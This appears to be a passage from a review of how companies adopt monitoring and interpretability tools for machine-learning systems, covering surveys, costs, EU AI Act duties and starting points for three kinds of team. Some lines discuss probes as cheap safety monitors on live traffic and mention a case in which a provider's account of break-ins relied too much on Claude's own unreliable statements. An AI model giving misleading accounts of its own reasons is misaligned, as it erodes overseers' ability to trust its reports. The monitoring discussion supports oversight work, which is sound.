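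*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, two thirds of them in teams of ten or fewer. Seventy-seven per cent said they monitored their models in production. That is probably higher than normal, since people who answer a survey about monitoring are likely to be interested in it. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the paper, found that most production models had no monitoring.

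About 40 per cent of the respondents needed three days or more to detect and fix a problem. Faster diagnosis could therefore be valuable, but the survey didn't measure diagnosis time separately from detection and repair time. When respondents chose what monitoring tools should do better, explanations of problems and their causes came last, with 7 per cent of the choices, while automatic set-up of monitors came first, with 19 per cent. Respondents could apparently tick several options, so more than 7 per cent of them may have wanted explanations.

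People's survey answers may differ from their practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes two that examined developers' code. One covered 85 open-source projects that used libraries for explanation, fairness or privacy, including SHAP. Developers on these projects still mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely logged anything about explanations. The other covered 53,925 projects and found that simple experiment trackers were far more common than drift monitoring or checks after deployment. The gap is probably exaggerated, because many open-source projects never serve live users and so have nothing to monitor.

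The review's two screeners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which full papers to include (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), and settled their disagreements by discussion. Another team might therefore have selected a rather different set of 44 papers.

### Who has used explanations

The best-known study of explanations in companies, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), drew on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them. Scores for input variables were the most common kind of explanation, usually computed with Shapley values (the basis of SHAP). The main users were engineers checking their own models before release, rather than the customers the models affected. Nobody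 reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole.

Engineers usually judged an explanation by comparing it with their own expectations or those of a specialist, such as a loan officer. This can expose a model that relies on something absurd, but it also encourages people to accept any explanation that sounds right. Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools.

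More recent users seem dissatisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in industry and five university researchers who worked on explaining language models. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven of the 15 participants reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. The team had looked for people with experience in the field, so unfamiliarity with the tools is an unlikely reason. One of the main difficulties was judging whether an explanation was any good.

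Explanations can help colleagues work together even when they don't reveal a fault. Participants in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, said that explanations helped other teams trust a model and accept its limitations. This benefits a company only if the explanations are correct, because a misleading one would build trust just as well.

### Access, skills and existing pipelines

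A company that rents a model through an API can't record the model's activations, because the API carries only inputs and outputs. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by the risks of the most powerful models, but many of those models are proprietary, and outsiders can't examine them. The company that hosts the model can run a probe and return its score, as Baseten does for Kimi K3, but the customer then depends on the host's choice of what to detect. The customer can also switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and accept the work of running it.

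Expertise is also scarce. Orgad and colleagues note that users need to understand a model's internals and several specialised libraries, and that people outside the field rarely make the effort when a simpler method exists. Staff turnover makes this worse. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues that after one employee left the company, others had trouble interpreting the data checks that person had set by hand. A probe would cause the same trouble if nobody had documented its training texts.

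A team can reduce this problem by starting with methods that one engineer can learn and explain to another, such as SHAP or a linear probe. Documentation is easier to keep up when it is part of ordinary work. Nirujan and colleagues describe DocML, a coding-notebook add-on that prompts data scientists to document a model while they build it. AI agents may eventually take over some of the specialist work, as Goodfire promises for its Silico platform.

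Even ordinary monitoring tools are hard to add to an existing pipeline. Naveed and colleagues asked their 91 respondents an open question about difficulties, and about 31 answered. Of the difficulties named, 40 per cent concerned extra work and running costs, 31 per cent set-up and 21 per cent integration with other systems. These percentages come from few people, but they are consistent with the evidence from developers' code. Developers adopt tools that help them immediately and resist those that require restructuring a pipeline.

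It helps to run the tool as a separate service that works on a copy of the traffic. Nirujan and colleagues describe a phishing detector in which separate services monitored changes in the data and the SHAP values. The developers reported that these services detected drift within 18 seconds, while the detector still responded in about 50 milliseconds at 2,300 requests a second. With this design, the detector can keep running if the monitor fails, which should make engineers more willing to try monitoring.

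Compute and storage are smaller obstacles than they first appear if a team is selective about what it stores and which models it checks. Some of Naveed and colleagues' respondents already struggled to store ordinary logs and metrics, but a team using a probe needs to store only the probe's score. A team can also reserve resource-intensive checks for its riskiest models. One framework in Nirujan and colleagues' review builds this approach into the release gate. Ramachandram and colleagues, who generally favour interpretability, accept that some low-stakes applications don't need it.

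### No measure of success, no owner

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability has no signal of success as clear as benchmark performance is for image classifiers, and that the research community does little to reward practical results. Reviewers may accept a paper for a new method that has no demonstrated use, yet dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Counting papers that only one reviewer criticised makes the figure look worse, but the share would probably be higher in the field as a whole, because these papers were submitted to a workshop about practical use.

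Companies have had the same difficulty. Bhatt and colleagues list eight explanation systems in use and the criterion each organisation used to judge its explanations. All eight criteria are mathematical, such as whether the variables' contributions add up to the model's output. None measures whether a loan officer made better decisions or an engineer repaired a fault sooner.

Orgad and colleagues suggest a better criterion: whether a finding leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A team could apply this by recording its plan before it uses the tool and what it does afterwards. The team should credit the tool only for what it adds beyond a cheaper method. It would also have to check that the changed decisions were improvements, because a misleading explanation can change a decision too.

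*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) examines why practitioners often can't use public tests for harms such as stereotyping in language models. Some tests don't measure what practitioners need. Others are useful, but practical and institutional obstacles keep practitioners from adopting them.

One obstacle is that nobody is responsible for the findings. In the studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, software engineers, machine-learning engineers, subject specialists and compliance staff were often unsure who should define, build and maintain each check. An engineer may not have the authority to delay a release, and the manager who does may not understand an SAE feature.

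Adding more alerts won't solve this. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action. Many teams also kept a central queue of faults, often with more entries than they could handle in time. If an interpretability tool reported 50 suspicious features a week, a team would probably add most of them to the end of that queue.

Some of the companies already partly addressed this with on-call rotations, in which one engineer takes responsibility for a model, usually for a week or two, and writes up every incident. On-call engineers could handle interpretability findings the same way if each finding came with example inputs, an estimate of how often the failure occurs and the name of someone who can approve a repair. Another company was working on a model to hide the kinds of alert that engineers had seldom acted on. That would be a poor choice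 for safety monitoring, because a rare but serious failure might look just like the alerts that people usually ignore.

Pressure to ship makes this work harder. The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to get from an idea to a trained model quickly, in some cases within a day, and when a model failed they wanted to restore the service first. Several teams released a change only if it improved a product metric, such as the share of visitors who subscribed. A diagnosis that doesn't affect such a metric is easy to postpone. But many companies release new versions to a small share of users first, sometimes 1 per cent. A team could run quick checks before that stage and do the slower analysis before it expands the release.

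### What the benefits are worth

An organisation could count four main benefits. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Benefit | What a team could measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Time from a failure's first appearance to its discovery | Single cases and developers' own tests |
| Shorter debugging | Working hours from a report to a confirmed cause | Experiments with planted faults; no measurements in working teams |
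| Cheaper monitoring | Compute per request at the same rate of missed failures | Measured on test sets by Google DeepMind |
| Evidence for auditors | Hours spent preparing a review, and faults the review finds | Interviews and prototypes |

Cheaper monitoring is the best-supported benefit, since DeepMind combined a probe with a language model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model alone. But this saves money only for a company that would otherwise pay for the language model, and it is a new expense for a team that has no monitor.

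It is hard to show that a tool detects failures earlier, because a team rarely knows what would have happened without it. OpenAI's unverified replay of the Hugging Face attack comes closest to comparing outcomes with and without a tool. Nirujan and colleagues describe a further problem in hospitals, where doctors who act on a warning and see the patient recover may never learn whether the warning was right.

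Claims about shorter debugging come mostly from vendors, and Goodfire gives no figures for Silico. A buyer should ask whether a tool would save more time than its upkeep takes. Suppose a hypothetical team has 12 incidents a year, each of which takes three working days to diagnose. A tool that cuts this time by a quarter would save nine days a year. If upkeep takes one day a month, the team would spend 12 days a year to save nine, so faster debugging alone would not justify the tool, even if installation took no time.

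The tool could still be worth buying if it prevents serious failures. Suppose installation takes 20 days, or 4 days a year when spread over five years. The yearly shortfall is then $12+4-9=7$ days. If a serious failure takes up 60 days of work, the tool has to prevent one about every nine years to break even. That may well be realistic, but no single team could confirm it in a reasonable time. Companies would have to pool their records of what the tools caught and missed.

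Interpretability may also help teams improve their training data. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used influence functions to identify harmful demonstrations. The robot's controller matched or beat the best earlier results when trained on 33 per cent of the original data. This result is encouraging for teams that pay people to produce training examples. But Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort.

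Auditors may value explanations even if engineers don't. At the financial companies in Bhatt and colleagues' study, every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment, and data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound. They also wanted to check whether small changes to the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output, which requires no access to the model's internals. In 2020, though, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* reported that much of the research on explanations had yet to reach regulators or other outsiders. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposals for producing audit evidence automatically, but fewer tests in realistic production settings.

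### What European law requires

A legal duty could lead a company to adopt a tool that doesn't pay for itself. The most important source of such duties is the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Nirujan and colleagues list risk management, continuous logging, robustness to unexpected inputs and meaningful human oversight among the things a company must demonstrate. The Act also requires providers to monitor these systems after release and to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output properly.

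These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Orgad and colleagues cite this article when they write that the Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk systems, which is true only in this limited sense. A bank might satisfy the article with a scoring model simple enough to read, or possibly with SHAP values that staff put into plain language. The Act doesn't require companies to use a particular interpretability method or to examine activations.

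The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But Ramachandram and colleagues observe that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one. A company could therefore produce explanations that sound plausible but tell people little about the model. Some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had already seen explainability treated as a formality.

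For a company preparing for 2027, logs and versioned records are the safest investment. The Act explicitly requires record-keeping, and every interpretability tool depends on a record of which model and data it is explaining. Several systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed also automatically block a new version if the required evidence is missing. This check can confirm that a file of SHAP values exists, but someone still has to read the file.

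### What three teams could adopt first

A team's choice of tools depends mainly on whether it has the weights and how many people it can spare.

| Team | Start with | Add later | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Probes on live traffic; feature searches in training transcripts | SAEs and verbal descriptions of activations for investigations | Agreeing what result would stop a release |
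| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Slice tests; scoring of the fine-tuning data | A linear probe for one known failure | Staff time and hardware |
| Company calling an API | Slice tests; reviews of transcripts and tool logs | Monitoring scores from the provider | No access to activations |

A frontier laboratory has the weights, the training data, every checkpoint and engineers who can modify an inference server. Probes are the obvious place to start, because the laboratory handles so much traffic that using them as a cheap first filter saves a lot of money. It can also spread the cost of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over many investigations and use AI agents for some of the reading. The harder problem is organisational. Anthropic, for example, has published detailed internal measurements of its models but no threshold at which those measurements would block a release. A laboratory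 that set such thresholds before testing would get more from the tools it already has.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has the same kinds of access on a smaller scale, but it may struggle just to run the model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of discussions on Hugging Face, found that loading and deploying models were the most common engineering problems. Users also had trouble with poor documentation and with fine-tuning, even when they used lightweight methods such as LoRA. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so the discussions don't show how common these problems are among all users. But they suggest that a small team has little time left for research tools.

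Such a team should first compare the model's scores on important slices before and after fine-tuning. It can then check the fine-tuning data with a vector filter, which takes about a minute per thousand examples. If one failure keeps coming back and the team has labelled examples of it, a linear probe is a sensible next step. Users with limited hardware often quantise their models, in which case the team should train and test the probe on the quantised version. Training its own SAE will rarely make sense for the team.

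A company that calls a model through an API can test only the model's behaviour. It can build a test set from its own customers' requests, look for kinds of request the model handles poorly, and turn confirmed failures into regression tests. It should rerun these tests regularly because the provider may change the model. If the model uses tools, the company can check the tool logs for answers that the tool's output doesn't support, as in Sentry's case of the invented conference speaker.

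The company shouldn't treat the model's own account of its reasons as a substitute for examining the model's internals. Anthropic has admitted that its first explanation of the break-ins relied too much on Claude's statements. If the provider offers a monitoring score, the company should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates on traffic like its own. If a task is important enough to need white-box checks, the company can move it to an open-weight model and leave the rest on the API. If the company also has a small predictive model of its own, such as a fraud detector, it can use SHAP on that model straight away.
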